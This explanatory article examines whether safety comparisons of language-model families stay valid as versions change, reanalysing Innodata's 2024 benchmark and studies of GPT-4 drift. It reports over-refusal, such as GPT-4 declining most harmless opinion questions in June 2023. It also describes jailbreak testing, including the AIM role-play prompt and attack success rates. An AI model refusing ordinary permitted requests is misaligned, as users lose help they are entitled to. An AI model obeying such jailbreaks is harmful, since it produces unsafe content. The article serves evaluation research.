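# Whether safety comparisons of named language-model families stay valid as the models are updated

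## What a safety comparison between model families claims

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using numerical weights that its developer set during training. Developers release these models under brand names: Meta has Llama, Google has Gemma, OpenAI has GPT, and Mistral AI uses its own name for most of its models. Researchers test the models for unsafe behaviour, such as giving instructions for a crime, and often publish the results as a ranking of the names, as the data company Innodata did in 2024 with Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT. The tests measure something much narrower than the lasting fact about the brands that readers tend to remember, and developers have kept changing the models behind the names. Whether a ranking is still valid depends first on what it claimed.

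### Families, generations and versions

A model family is all the models that a developer releases under one name. A generation is a numbered major release within the family, so Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are two generations of Gemma. A checkpoint is the fixed set of weights that a researcher runs, and a generation usually contains several checkpoints.

The name "Llama 2", for example, covers six checkpoints that behave very differently. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's release of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each size came as a base model, which only continues text, and a Chat model, which Meta trained further for dialogue and safety. On ToxiGen, a test that counts toxic outputs, the 70-billion base model produced toxic text 24.60% of the time, while the Chat model of the same size did so 0.01% of the time. No single figure can therefore describe Llama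 2, or the wider Llama family, on that test.

Minor version numbers matter too, and writers often drop them. Mistral AI has used the name Mistral 7B for several releases, including version 0.2 and version 0.3. Version 0.2 is dated December 2023 in its model card (Mistral AI, *Mistral 7B*, 2023), and version 0.3 is presented as a minor update of May 2024 in a later card (Mistral AI, *Mistral 7B*, 2024). Each version has two sets of weights, so these two versions alone account for four checkpoints, including Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. In February 2024, Mistral AI also renamed mistral-tiny to open-mistral-7b on its own service, with mistral-tiny-2312 as another name for the same model.

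The Llama 2 and Mistral 7B checkpoints are open-weight models, which anyone can download, keep and run. GPT-4 is a hosted model, which users can reach only through OpenAI's service and which OpenAI can change or withdraw. Some hosted model names identify a snapshot, a dated version that the provider says it holds fixed, such as gpt-4-0613 from June 2023. Others are aliases, undated names that the provider can point to a different snapshot. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* page, the alias gpt-4 pointed to gpt-4-0613 in May 2026.

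An alias does not always point to the newest version of a model. On OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page, the alias gpt-4o points to a snapshot from August 2024, although OpenAI also lists one from November 2024. Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, mistral-medium-latest points to the latest generally available version regardless of generation, while mistral-medium-3 stays within generation 3. A study that reports only an alias therefore doesn't identify the model it tested, unless it also gives the test date and someone recorded where the alias pointed at the time.

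Open-weight and hosted models age differently as a result. Mistral AI gives March 30, 2025 as the retirement date of Mistral 7B v0.2 and still offers the weights under a permissive licence. A researcher who saved the weights can run them unchanged years later, though they become less relevant as newer models replace them. A hosted model can also become outdated, and it can change under the same name or become unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind the alias chat-latest on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. According to its *Deprecations* page, it shut off access to the snapshot gpt-4-0125-preview on March 26, 2026.

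### From a prompt to a score

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring whether the responses are safe. The tester sends each prompt to the model and records the response. A judge then decides whether the response counts as unsafe. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model. Finally, the tester combines the verdicts into one number.

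Touvron and colleagues used human raters to compare the safety of Llama 2-Chat with that of other models. They collected roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, written to draw out unsafe responses; 1,351 were single messages and 623 were longer conversations. Three raters marked each response from 1 (severe safety violation) to 5 (no violation and very helpful). A mark of 1 or 2 counted as a violation, and the majority decided. The main score was the share of responses judged to be violations. By that measure Llama 2-Chat did as well as or better than the other models in the test, with ChatGPT and Falcon next and MPT and Vicuna behind them. Touvron and colleagues warned that the raters worked from content standards likely to favour Llama 2-Chat. Meta had written those standards and trained Llama 2-Chat with them in mind.

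A score of this type is usually called an attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of adversarial prompts whose responses the judge counts as unsafe, so lower is safer. A refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines. Whether a high refusal rate is good depends on the prompts, because declining harmless requests is over-refusal. Touvron and colleagues, who call it false refusal, measured it partly with 210 prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. They found that over-refusal rose as they added safety data to training, though it stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary requests.

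Over-refusal matters because a system that declined every prompt would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful prompts (the always-refuse baseline). Falcon came some way towards that score in Meta's evaluation. Its responses were typically one or two sentences long, which left little room for unsafe content, and raters found them less helpful. A low ASR alone therefore doesn't show whether a model handles dangerous requests well or gives little help with any request.

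Five things go into a score of this kind:

score = f(checkpoint, configuration, prompt set, judge, date)

The configuration is everything set around the weights: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the chat format, any filters, the reasoning mode, and the decoding settings, which are the rules for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. One decoding setting is temperature, which controls how much chance enters that choice. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a notation for most of this. A system L with configuration φ turns a prompt P into a response L(P; φ), and a judge J maps the response to 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. With one response to each of n prompts, the attack success rate is

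ASR = (1/n) Σ J(L(Pᵢ; φ); Pᵢ).

The formula doesn't include the date of the test. The date hardly matters for an open-weight model scored by a human or a downloadable judge, but for a hosted model it determines which version L refers to. On September 25, 2026, for instance, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, kept both names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. J is uncertain in the same way when the judge is a hosted model.

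### From a score to a claim about a family

Suppose a checkpoint from one model family scores 0.87 in a study and a checkpoint from another family scores 0.80. The score is the share of responses that the judge rated safe, so 0.87 corresponds to an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.13. A reader who concludes that the first family is safer has made several inferences. Each row of this table adds one assumption to those above it.

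| Claim | Assumption added |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint, in this configuration, scored 0.87 on these prompts with this judge on this date. | Record-keeping: the study reports correctly what it ran. |
| It would score about 0.87 on other prompts of the same kind. | Sampling: the prompts fairly represent that kind, and there are enough of them. |
| About 87% of its responses to such prompts are safe. | Judging: the judge's verdicts match a sensible definition of harm. |
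| It is safer than the checkpoint that scored 0.80. | Comparability: both numbers estimate the same quantity, with the same errors, and that quantity is what the reader means by safety. |
| It is safer in the products people use. | Deployment: the tested configuration resembles the one in use. |
| Its family is safer than the other family. | Representation: the tested checkpoint stands for the other sizes, versions and generations. |
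| Its family is safer today. | Persistence: later releases have left the order as it was. |

Standard statistics help mainly with sampling error. If the study used 100 prompts, the usual 95% margin around 0.87 is about 0.07 either way, as large as the gap between the two checkpoints. With 2,000 prompts, the margin shrinks to about 0.015 and the gap is clear. But more prompts don't make a checkpoint more representative of its family. A study that runs 10,000 prompts on one checkpoint per family still has a sample of one from each, and the difference between the base and Chat versions of Llama 2 shows how much models can vary within one generation.

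### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova and her co-authors, all of them Microsoft employees, offer the most careful account of the middle of this table. They ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared, and begin with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 40% of patients on standard care are alive after three years, against 65% of those on a new treatment. The statement that a larger share survived on the new treatment is a descriptive claim about the people in the trial. The statement that the treatment would help other patients is an inferential claim. The statement that it is superior is an evaluative claim, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and perhaps cost.

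The observed survival rates are estimates of the rates in the whole patient population, which are called the estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that the comparison people care about is always between estimands, and that the estimates are evidence for it.

For a language model, the estimand is the probability α that an attack really succeeds. Its definition requires a probabilistic threat model with three parts: criteria s for what counts as undesirable behaviour, a distribution 𝒟 of harmful requests, and conditions such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. No study can observe s or 𝒟 directly, so studies use a judge J in place of the criteria and a finite prompt set D in place of the distribution. The definition must be precise and also capture something that people would recognise as safety, since a study could define unsafe responses as those containing the word "hibiscus"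 and measure that perfectly.

They argue that a meaningful comparison needs both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the quantities being estimated, and measurement validity means that the attack success rates accurately measure those quantities.

The trial's comparison would be incoherent if the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care. Two-year survival in any group is at least as high as three-year survival, so the new treatment would have an advantage even if it worked no better, and adding patients would not fix this. Chouldechova and colleagues find the same problem in published work on jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings chosen to get round a model's safety training. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method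 against Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for a rival method called GCG. For their own method they drew 392 responses per prompt and scored the most promising one, while for GCG they drew a single response. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two success rates measure different things, and an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues with repeated sampling at different temperatures supports that reading. A comparison of model families has the same flaw if the testers give one model more tries than another.

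Even when the estimands match, poorly chosen prompts can make the measurements poor. Chu and colleagues assembled 160 prompts that were meant to violate the usage policies of large providers, and reported that between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) succeeded without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts under "Political Activities", would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answers acceptable prompts gets a worse safety score for ordinary helpfulness.

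The judge is the other reason, and here the damage to a comparison can be hard to see. Let TPR be the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. The expected score is then

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two equally unsafe systems, with α = 0.5 for both, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASR is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The judge is equally accurate on both systems but makes a different mix of mistakes, which produces a 14-point gap between equally unsafe systems. This can happen in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often mistook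 one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Using the same prompts, settings and judge for every model therefore does not make a comparison fair by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, which jailbreak studies rarely do. This is a demanding standard, and a study that misses it may still rank two models correctly, even with a flawed judge. The two conditions together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but they are not necessary for a correct ranking. However, readers cannot tell from the study's scores whether its ranking is right, and the authors often cannot correct it later unless they logged the experiment in fine detail.

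An important limit of the clinical analogy is that a drug keeps its formula after the trial ends, whereas a model family changes as it is updated. The framework covers whether a comparison was sound for the systems tested, but not how long the finding lasts.

### Three meanings of "valid"

Asking whether a published comparison is valid can therefore mean asking whether the result was right when published, whether someone else can reproduce it, or whether it holds for the models people use now. The answers are largely independent.

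A result can be correct even if it can no longer be reproduced. If a careful study used gpt-4-0125-preview before March 2026, its findings did not become wrong when OpenAI withdrew that snapshot, but outsiders now have no ordinary way to check them. Reproducing a result also doesn't show that the test measures safety well. Anyone with the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat can rerun the 160 prompts used by Chu and colleagues, with the original settings and judge, and should get a figure close to the original 31%, but the test would still count advice on dating apps as a safety failure.

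A result can also be correct and reproducible but out of date. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 will behave in 2027 as it did in 2023, given the same configuration. But Mistral AI now directs users to Ministral 3 8B, and a score for the older checkpoint does not measure the newer one. The old score may still be a reasonable guess at the new model's safety if safety rankings tend to carry over from one generation to the next, but only tests of successive generations can show whether they do.

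The age of a safety comparison matters more for some uses than for others. A researcher studying how Meta's safety training changed Llama 2 can use an old result as long as it was correct and others can check it. A company choosing a model this month needs to know about the models now available, and even a flawless comparison from 2024 is only indirect evidence about them.

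## The 2024 comparison of Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT, read version by version

In April 2024, Innodata released *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT* (Nadeau, Kroutikov and colleagues, 2024), which tested two models from each family on 14 new datasets. The paper gives a verdict on each family and lists the results for all eight models in an appendix. Several of the verdicts look different when the two models in each family are considered separately.

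The authors worked at Innodata, which sells data and evaluation services. Its sales page, *Model Evaluation Toolkit for LLMs*, offers the testing tool for free and custom datasets, with more than 5,000 prompts, for purchase. Innodata therefore benefits commercially if its tests appear to find real faults. This is no reason to dismiss the results, and readers can check the main claims using the appendix.

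### What Innodata tested

The four pairs of models differ in kind:

- Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion weights (7B and 13B): two sizes from one generation.
- Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and v0.2: two successive versions of the same size.
- Gemma 2B and 7B, both trained to follow instructions: two sizes from one generation.
- gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-0125-preview: snapshots from two generations, the second of which OpenAI has since shut off.

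Nadeau and colleagues had in mind an office worker who uses a language model to write summaries, reports and internal messages. They recognised that people disagree about what is safe. A question about making an explosion might be acceptable in a tool for chemists, but not in a maths assistant for schoolchildren. Their prompts therefore said what the model should treat as inappropriate, gave the exact words it should use to refuse, and included a worked example. This means the scores measure how well a model follows stated safety instructions, not what it would do without them.

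The team built 11 of the datasets programmatically from existing collections, and subject specialists wrote the other three by hand. Each test set contains between 100 and 654 prompts. The team used at most 250 from each, so no model answered more than 3,296 prompts in total.

Three datasets test factuality. In each, the model reads a news article and checks a summary or a single claim against it. In one, it must say whether the claim is correct or incorrect.

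One dataset tests what the study calls hallucination, meaning made-up information. It mixes school maths problems, which contain everything needed to solve them, with difficult questions that usually require web browsing or other tools. The model is asked whether it can solve each problem. A high score means it told the two types apart, which is a much narrower ability than avoiding made-up information in general.

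Seven datasets test toxicity. The model receives a sentence and a task, such as translating it, paraphrasing it or correcting its grammar. The model should refuse if the sentence is toxic and do the task if it is harmless. Two of the seven are multi-turn, and their prompts already include the correct answer, presented as the assistant's earlier reply. The user then complains that the answer was wrong and asks again, and the model should repeat it.

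The three hand-written datasets cover bias, jailbreaking and finance. The finance set mixes several tasks and kinds of risk. Some of the hand-written prompts are as long as 8,000 tokens.

### How a response earned points

A program scored every response by comparing it with an expected answer. It calculated two numbers and kept the higher:

BEST-OF = max(PEM, ROUGE-2)

PEM (prefix exact match) is 1 if the response begins with the expected answer, ignoring case and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. It suits short, fixed answers. ROUGE-2, which suits longer text, measures how many two-word sequences the response shares with the expected answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

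This rule can miss refusals and can also give credit to harmful answers. On the jailbreaking set, the most common expected answer is "Sorry, I cannot help". The reply "I can't assist with that request" is also a refusal, but it would score 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the expected answer. A reply that began with the expected phrase and then gave the harmful instructions would score 1.

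When the expected answer is one word, ROUGE-2 is always 0 because a single word contains no two-word sequence. Only the opening of the response counts, so a model that replies "The claim is correct" scores 0 if the expected answer is "CORRECT".

Another problem with the toxicity tests is that Nadeau and colleagues list each harmless sentence, unchanged, as the expected answer. That works reasonably well for correcting grammar, where most of the words stay the same, but a good paraphrase or poem changes most of the wording and would score low. This may explain why neither GPT model scored above 0.61 on paraphrasing or 0.59 on poetry.

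The study includes a useful reference point for these scores, the result of giving the most common expected answer to every prompt. On the ten datasets covering toxicity, bias, jailbreaking and finance, that answer is a refusal, so the result is an always-refuse baseline. On the factuality sets the answer is "N/A", "Good" or "CORRECT", and on the hallucination set it is "Can solve", the opposite of a refusal. Nadeau and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a refusal in all cases.

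The baseline, which refuses every prompt, scores 0.92 on jailbreaking because nearly all the prompts in that test call for a refusal. It scores between 0.54 and 0.62 on the toxicity tests and only 0.08 on finance.

### The published verdicts

For each dataset, Nadeau and colleagues gave each family the higher of its two models' scores. They concluded that GPT excelled at all levels of safety. Among the open-weight families, they judged Llama 2 good at factuality and handling toxicity but the most prone to hallucination. Mistral hallucinated least, handled toxicity badly, and did well on finance and in multi-turn conversations. Gemma was balanced but behind the others.

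Some of these verdicts don't match even the family scores. Llama 2 and Gemma tied on hallucination at 0.55, so there is no basis in that test for calling Llama 2 the worst. On factuality, Nadeau and colleagues placed Llama 2 well above the constant-answer baseline. It was ahead by 0.05 and 0.06 on two of the three datasets, but on the third it scored 0.70 against the baseline's 0.86. Mistral scored 0.77 on that dataset, and its average across all three was 0.63, the same as the baseline's and slightly higher than Llama 2's 0.62.

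No open-weight model beat a baseline that refuses every request on any of the seven toxicity datasets. Of the six models' 42 scores, one equalled the baseline (Llama 2 7B, with 0.57 on a decryption puzzle) and the other 41 fell below it. Llama 2 was still the best of the three families on the single-turn toxicity tests.

Nadeau and colleagues called their results on bias and jailbreaking inconclusive. Gemma scored at or near the baseline on both tests because it refused most or all of the prompts, and they couldn't tell whether the refusals came from its safety training or from copying the refusal wording in the instructions. They planned to add more harmless prompts to the jailbreaking set.

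### The same results by version

The table gives each model's scores from the appendix. The toxicity column averages the five single-turn datasets, and the factuality column averages all three factuality datasets. The last row gives the constant answer's score.

| Model | Jailbreaking | Hallucination | Multi-turn grammar | Toxicity (average) | Factuality (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
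| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Constant answer | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

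The largest gap between versions is in the jailbreaking column, where Mistral v0.1 scored 0.87 and v0.2 scored 0.09. The published score for the Mistral family was the v0.1 result, which made Mistral look about as resistant as Llama 2 (0.86) and Gemma (0.91). The difference between the two versions of this Mistral model was about 15 times the difference between the highest and lowest of these three family scores.

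Because v0.2 may have refused many of the jailbreaking prompts in its own words, its score of 0.09 doesn't prove that it complied with 91% of them. Nadeau and colleagues mention wrongly worded refusals as one way in which the two Mistral models differed. v0.2 also scored far below v0.1 on two other tests with fixed refusal phrases, bias (0.09 against 0.36) and the decryption puzzle (0.02 against 0.52). The score of 0.87 doesn't apply to v0.2 whatever the cause, but only the responses could show how much of the drop came from unsafe answers and how much from wording.

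The strengths that the study attributes to Mistral also belong to different versions, so no single Mistral model has the published combination. The lead on hallucination comes from v0.2, which scored 0.76, whereas v0.1 scored 0.56, barely above the constant-answer baseline. The strong multi-turn results come from v0.1, whose grammar score rose slightly from 0.32 in the single-turn test to 0.36 when the user pushed back. With the same pushback, v0.2 fell from 0.34 to 0.15 on grammar and from 0.26 to 0.06 on translation.

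Gemma's profile also combines two models. All five of its single-turn toxicity scores come from the 2B model, while its top scores on bias and jailbreaking come from the 7B model. Nadeau and colleagues wrote that the 2B model did worse than every other model, and suggested that models need a certain minimum size to handle complex language. But in their appendix, the 2B model outscored the 7B model on nine datasets, lost on four and tied on one.

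Llama 2's two models are closer together, but the family's scores also came from both. All three factuality scores came from the 13B model, and the toxicity scores came from the 7B model, except on translation, where the two tied.

Nadeau and colleagues called GPT-4 the winner in the GPT family across all kinds of safety, but GPT-3.5 scored higher on five datasets: jailbreaking, paraphrasing, poetry and both translation tests. They did note that this GPT-4 snapshot carried out toxic tasks more often than GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI had released it to reduce "laziness", its term for leaving tasks unfinished. They concluded that OpenAI had given up a little safety in return. If they are right, an update that improved the product for most users also lowered its score on a safety test.

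Some of the family findings still hold when the versions are separated. Every Llama 2 model has a higher toxicity average than the models in the other open-weight families, although the 13B model is less than 0.01 above Gemma 2B. Both Mistral versions beat the other open-weight models on finance and multi-turn grammar. Mistral also ranks first on hallucination with either version, but v0.1 leads by only 0.01.

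The jailbreaking order is much less stable. Only two of the eight ways to pick one model from each open-weight family reproduce the published order of Gemma first, Mistral second and Llama 2 third. Both use Gemma 7B and Mistral v0.1. Mistral comes last by a wide margin in any selection that includes v0.2.

Copies of the results can omit version information. A public leaderboard that reproduces scores from Nadeau and colleagues lists the open-weight models only as Llama2, Mistral and Gemma. It also lists GPT-4 with 0.50 for bias and 0.91 for jailbreaking. The bias score is GPT-4's, but the jailbreaking score is GPT-3.5's; GPT-4 scored 0.84 for jailbreaking. The original tables used the label "GPT" for whichever of the two models did better on each test, and the leaderboard labels these combined results "GPT-4".

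### Does taking the better score reduce randomness?

Nadeau and colleagues argued that reporting the better score would reduce randomness and make the evaluation stronger. They had seen that the two models in a family often split the best results, and that one could score badly because it worded its answers slightly differently. They put this down to the random element in how language models generate text.

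This argument has some merit in an idealised case where the two models are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The better of the two scores then has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − 1/π), or about 0.83σ, so it varies less than a single score. But the average of the two varies even less, with a standard deviation of σ/√2, or about 0.71σ. The average is also unbiased, whereas the better score is too high by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, on average.

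The appendix shows that the models were not close to this case. With 250 prompts, random variation in the responses gives a score a standard deviation of about 0.03 at most. Two equally good models would be very unlikely to differ by 0.20, which is more than four standard deviations of the difference between their scores. The two Mistral models differ by at least 0.20 on six of the 14 datasets, the two Gemma models on six, and the two Llama 2 models on one.

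Most of these gaps must therefore come from lasting differences between the models, including how they word refusals. A model that consistently words its refusals differently will lose the same points on every run of the test. Reporting the other model's score instead hides this problem without fixing it.

The choice also improves some families' results more than others'. This table averages each family's results over all 14 datasets, first using both models and then using only the better score on each dataset.

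| Family | Average of both models | Average of the better scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.414 | 0.439 | 0.026 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.432 | 0.097 |
| Gemma | 0.282 | 0.374 | 0.092 |

Counting only the better scores, rather than both models in each family, raises the averages of Mistral and Gemma more than three times as much as Llama 2's, because the models within each of those two families are less alike. It cuts Llama 2's lead over Mistral from 0.079 to 0.007. These averages show how strongly the reporting rule affected the comparison, but they have little meaning as a measure of safety because the tests are so different.

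The better score estimates what a company could achieve by testing both models and choosing the right one for each task. A company that uses one model for everything would get all of that model's scores, including the bad ones.

### Other differences between the families

Nadeau and colleagues also tested the families under different conditions. They gave Llama 2 system messages that defined the task and what counted as a safe answer. They tried the same with Mistral, found that its performance dropped in every case, and reported its results without system messages. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so they ran it without any. They don't say whether they put the missing text in the user's message instead.

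The testers dropped Mistral's system message after seeing that it made the results worse. This is reasonable, since a developer using Mistral would do the same, and it means the study compares each family in a form that suits it. But the testers don't report a similar trial for Llama 2, and they don't give Mistral's scores with system messages, so readers can't tell how much this choice mattered.

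The comparison also confounds model size with family. The open-weight models range from 2 to 13 billion parameters. For practical reasons, Nadeau and colleagues ran only the smaller open-weight models and left the larger ones for later work. Only three of the six can be compared at roughly equal size: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and either Mistral version. Their toxicity ranking differs from the published one. Llama 2 7B is still first at 0.46, but Gemma 7B, at 0.14, falls below both Mistral versions.

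All the scores partly reflect how well the models followed the required format. Nadeau and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts models that are worse at following instructions at a disadvantage, but consider this acceptable for a test that works with every model. Gemma was especially disadvantaged. On one factuality dataset, its models scored 0.01 and 0.00, where answering "Good" every time would have scored 0.86. On another, the researchers saw that Gemma often gave the right answer in the wrong form. A low score there suggests that Gemma would be awkward for a company to use in an automated system, but not that it gets facts wrong.

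The format problem also weakens the paper's main argument that its datasets are valid, which rests on GPT's large lead over the small open-weight models. GPT would lead by a wide margin if it were much safer, but also if it were merely better at producing the exact wording requested.

Nadeau and colleagues also don't report the temperature or any other decoding setting, and the instructions that Innodata published with the code don't include any. Those instructions cover the hardware, the software to install and a single script that runs everything. The team used Innodata's own testing tool, *RedLite*, whose introductory example specifies a model, a dataset and a scoring rule but no decoding settings.

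If the script also left these settings alone, each open-weight model probably ran with its developer's defaults. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the guide to a widely used program for running such models, explains that each model loads with its own file of default generation settings. Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma could therefore have run with different settings, and the published scores would not show it. The missing settings also matter for the paper's own explanation. If the models always chose the most probable next token, their answers would have varied little from run to run, leaving hardly any randomness for the better score to reduce.

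### The revision of February 2025

Innodata updated the project on February 10, 2025. Innodata says it revised all the datasets and made "100s of ground truth corrections", meaning changes to the expected answers. It also tested newer open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights and added GPT-4o as an upper limit. The narrower size range removed one weakness of the 2024 comparison.

The corrections could affect the original scores. The 14 test sets contained 4,333 prompts, so if only 200 of the corrections fell in them, nearly 5% of the expected answers would have changed. That could move a score by up to about 0.05, which is the whole spread between the open-weight families on jailbreaking in 2024. The corrections might also have been concentrated in a few datasets, or have affected every model equally. Without a list of changes by dataset, readers can't tell which of the 2024 results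 the corrections affected.

The new results appear on Innodata's *LLM Scoreboard*, which gives February 6, 2025 as the test date. It lists instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral Nemo, Gemma 2 9B, OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. In one of its rankings, GPT-4o is first with 0.69, followed by a Llama model and a DeepSeek model. The scoreboard also has a deviation column next to each score, which the 2024 tables lacked, and it identifies specific models instead of whole families.

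None of the eight models from 2024 is among those named. Innodata changed the expected answers and the models at the same time, so a difference between a 2024 score and a 2025 score could come from either change. The scoreboard therefore can't show whether Llama, Mistral or Gemma became safer between the two dates, or whether the corrected answers would have changed the 2024 ranking.

The scoring software and the wider collection of datasets have changed too. The example in an early version of Innodata's *RedLite* used a component called PrefixMetric, and a later version uses MatchMetric. By March 2026, Innodata listed 44 datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, including newer series whose names begin with rt2, rt3 and rt4. RedLite's example code requests a dataset by name without a version number, so if Innodata corrected a dataset under its old name, the same code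 would now fetch different expected answers.

The open-weight half of the original study still takes fairly little computing to repeat. Innodata ran the whole benchmark in about 24 hours on a server with one graphics processor. Anyone who has both sets of expected answers could score one of the 2024 models against each and see how much the corrections changed its score. If Innodata kept the original responses and the prompts did not change, it could make the same check for all eight models without running any of them again.

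## Hosted models that change or disappear under the same name

Anyone who kept the six open-weight checkpoints from Innodata's 2024 comparison can still run them, but OpenAI decided which version of the two GPT models to serve under each name and for how long.

### What happens between a name and a response

A program that uses a hosted model sends a prompt and a model name over the internet. Several things then happen out of the user's sight:

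1. The service looks up which snapshot the name currently stands for.
2. The service may add a system prompt of its own and run a filter over the user's prompt.
3. The weights produce a response, with a numerical precision and default decoding settings that the provider chose.
4. The service may filter the response before returning it.

The provider can change any of these steps without changing the name. The alias gpt-3.5-turbo is an example of a change to the first step. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 it pointed to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a snapshot from January 2024. A 2023 study that calls its model only gpt-3.5-turbo must therefore have tested an earlier version.

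If the request passes through another company, that company can also send it to a different model. Make, whose software links online services into automated workflows, did this in 2026. Its notice *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* told customers that they could no longer select five OpenAI model names from that date. Existing workflows that used those names would keep running, but Make would send their requests to GPT-4.1, and the menu might still show the old name. The notice said that customers didn't need to do anything and that outputs "may vary slightly".

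This probably helped businesses whose workflows would otherwise have stopped, but it can mislead anyone running a safety test. One of the five names was gpt-4-0125-preview, the GPT-4 model in Innodata's comparison. Someone who ran Innodata's prompts through an old Make workflow in April 2026 could have seen that name on the screen while receiving answers from GPT-4.1. Make's notice gives no measurements to support the word "slightly", and even two snapshots of GPT-4 made three months apart have differed a lot.

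### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots at the time, so the study measured the change that users of an undated model name would notice when that name switched from one version to the other. The researchers kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce randomness.

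For the safety task, they wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. They then asked the same questions inside a popular jailbreak called AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian"), a made-up story that asks the model to play an unfiltered, amoral chatbot. The table gives the share of questions that each version answered directly, so lower is safer.

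| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4, AIM jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, AIM jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

On plain questions, GPT-3.5 was clearly the safer model in March. By June GPT-4 was ahead, but only by three questions in 100, which could easily be chance. On jailbreak prompts, GPT-4 was safer in both months, and its lead grew from 22 points to 65. A ranking based on the March results for plain questions would have been out of date by June.

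The drops for GPT-4 are too large to be due to chance, but GPT-3.5's rise from two answers to eight could be. Chen and colleagues measured random variation directly on another task, a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Between the March and June versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

A small change in overall score can also hide larger changes in individual answers. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

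GPT-4's refusals changed too. In March it often explained at length why it would not answer, while in June it tended to give a one-line apology. The average response to a sensitive question shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", it followed the instruction on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. These changes have little to do with harm, but they would affect any score that depends on the wording of a refusal, such as Innodata's.

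Because a model should decline all 100 sensitive questions, the test can't separate better judgement from a general reluctance to answer. The opinion survey suggests that GPT-4 had become more reluctant in general. It answered 97.6% of the survey questions in March and only 22.1% in June, even though poll questions are not dangerous requests. A model does, however, have good reasons to keep out of political arguments.

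### Does changed behaviour mean lost capability?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the first version of the study didn't show that GPT-4 was getting worse, though many readers had taken it as proof. They distinguished what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gains its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and isn't repeated. Its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that developers carry out regularly. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it, so a model may fail on an old prompt and still succeed on a new one.

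Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence came from a maths task. The first version of the study asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. The pair added 500 numbers that were each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the apparent drop in accuracy was mostly a change in the model's default guess.

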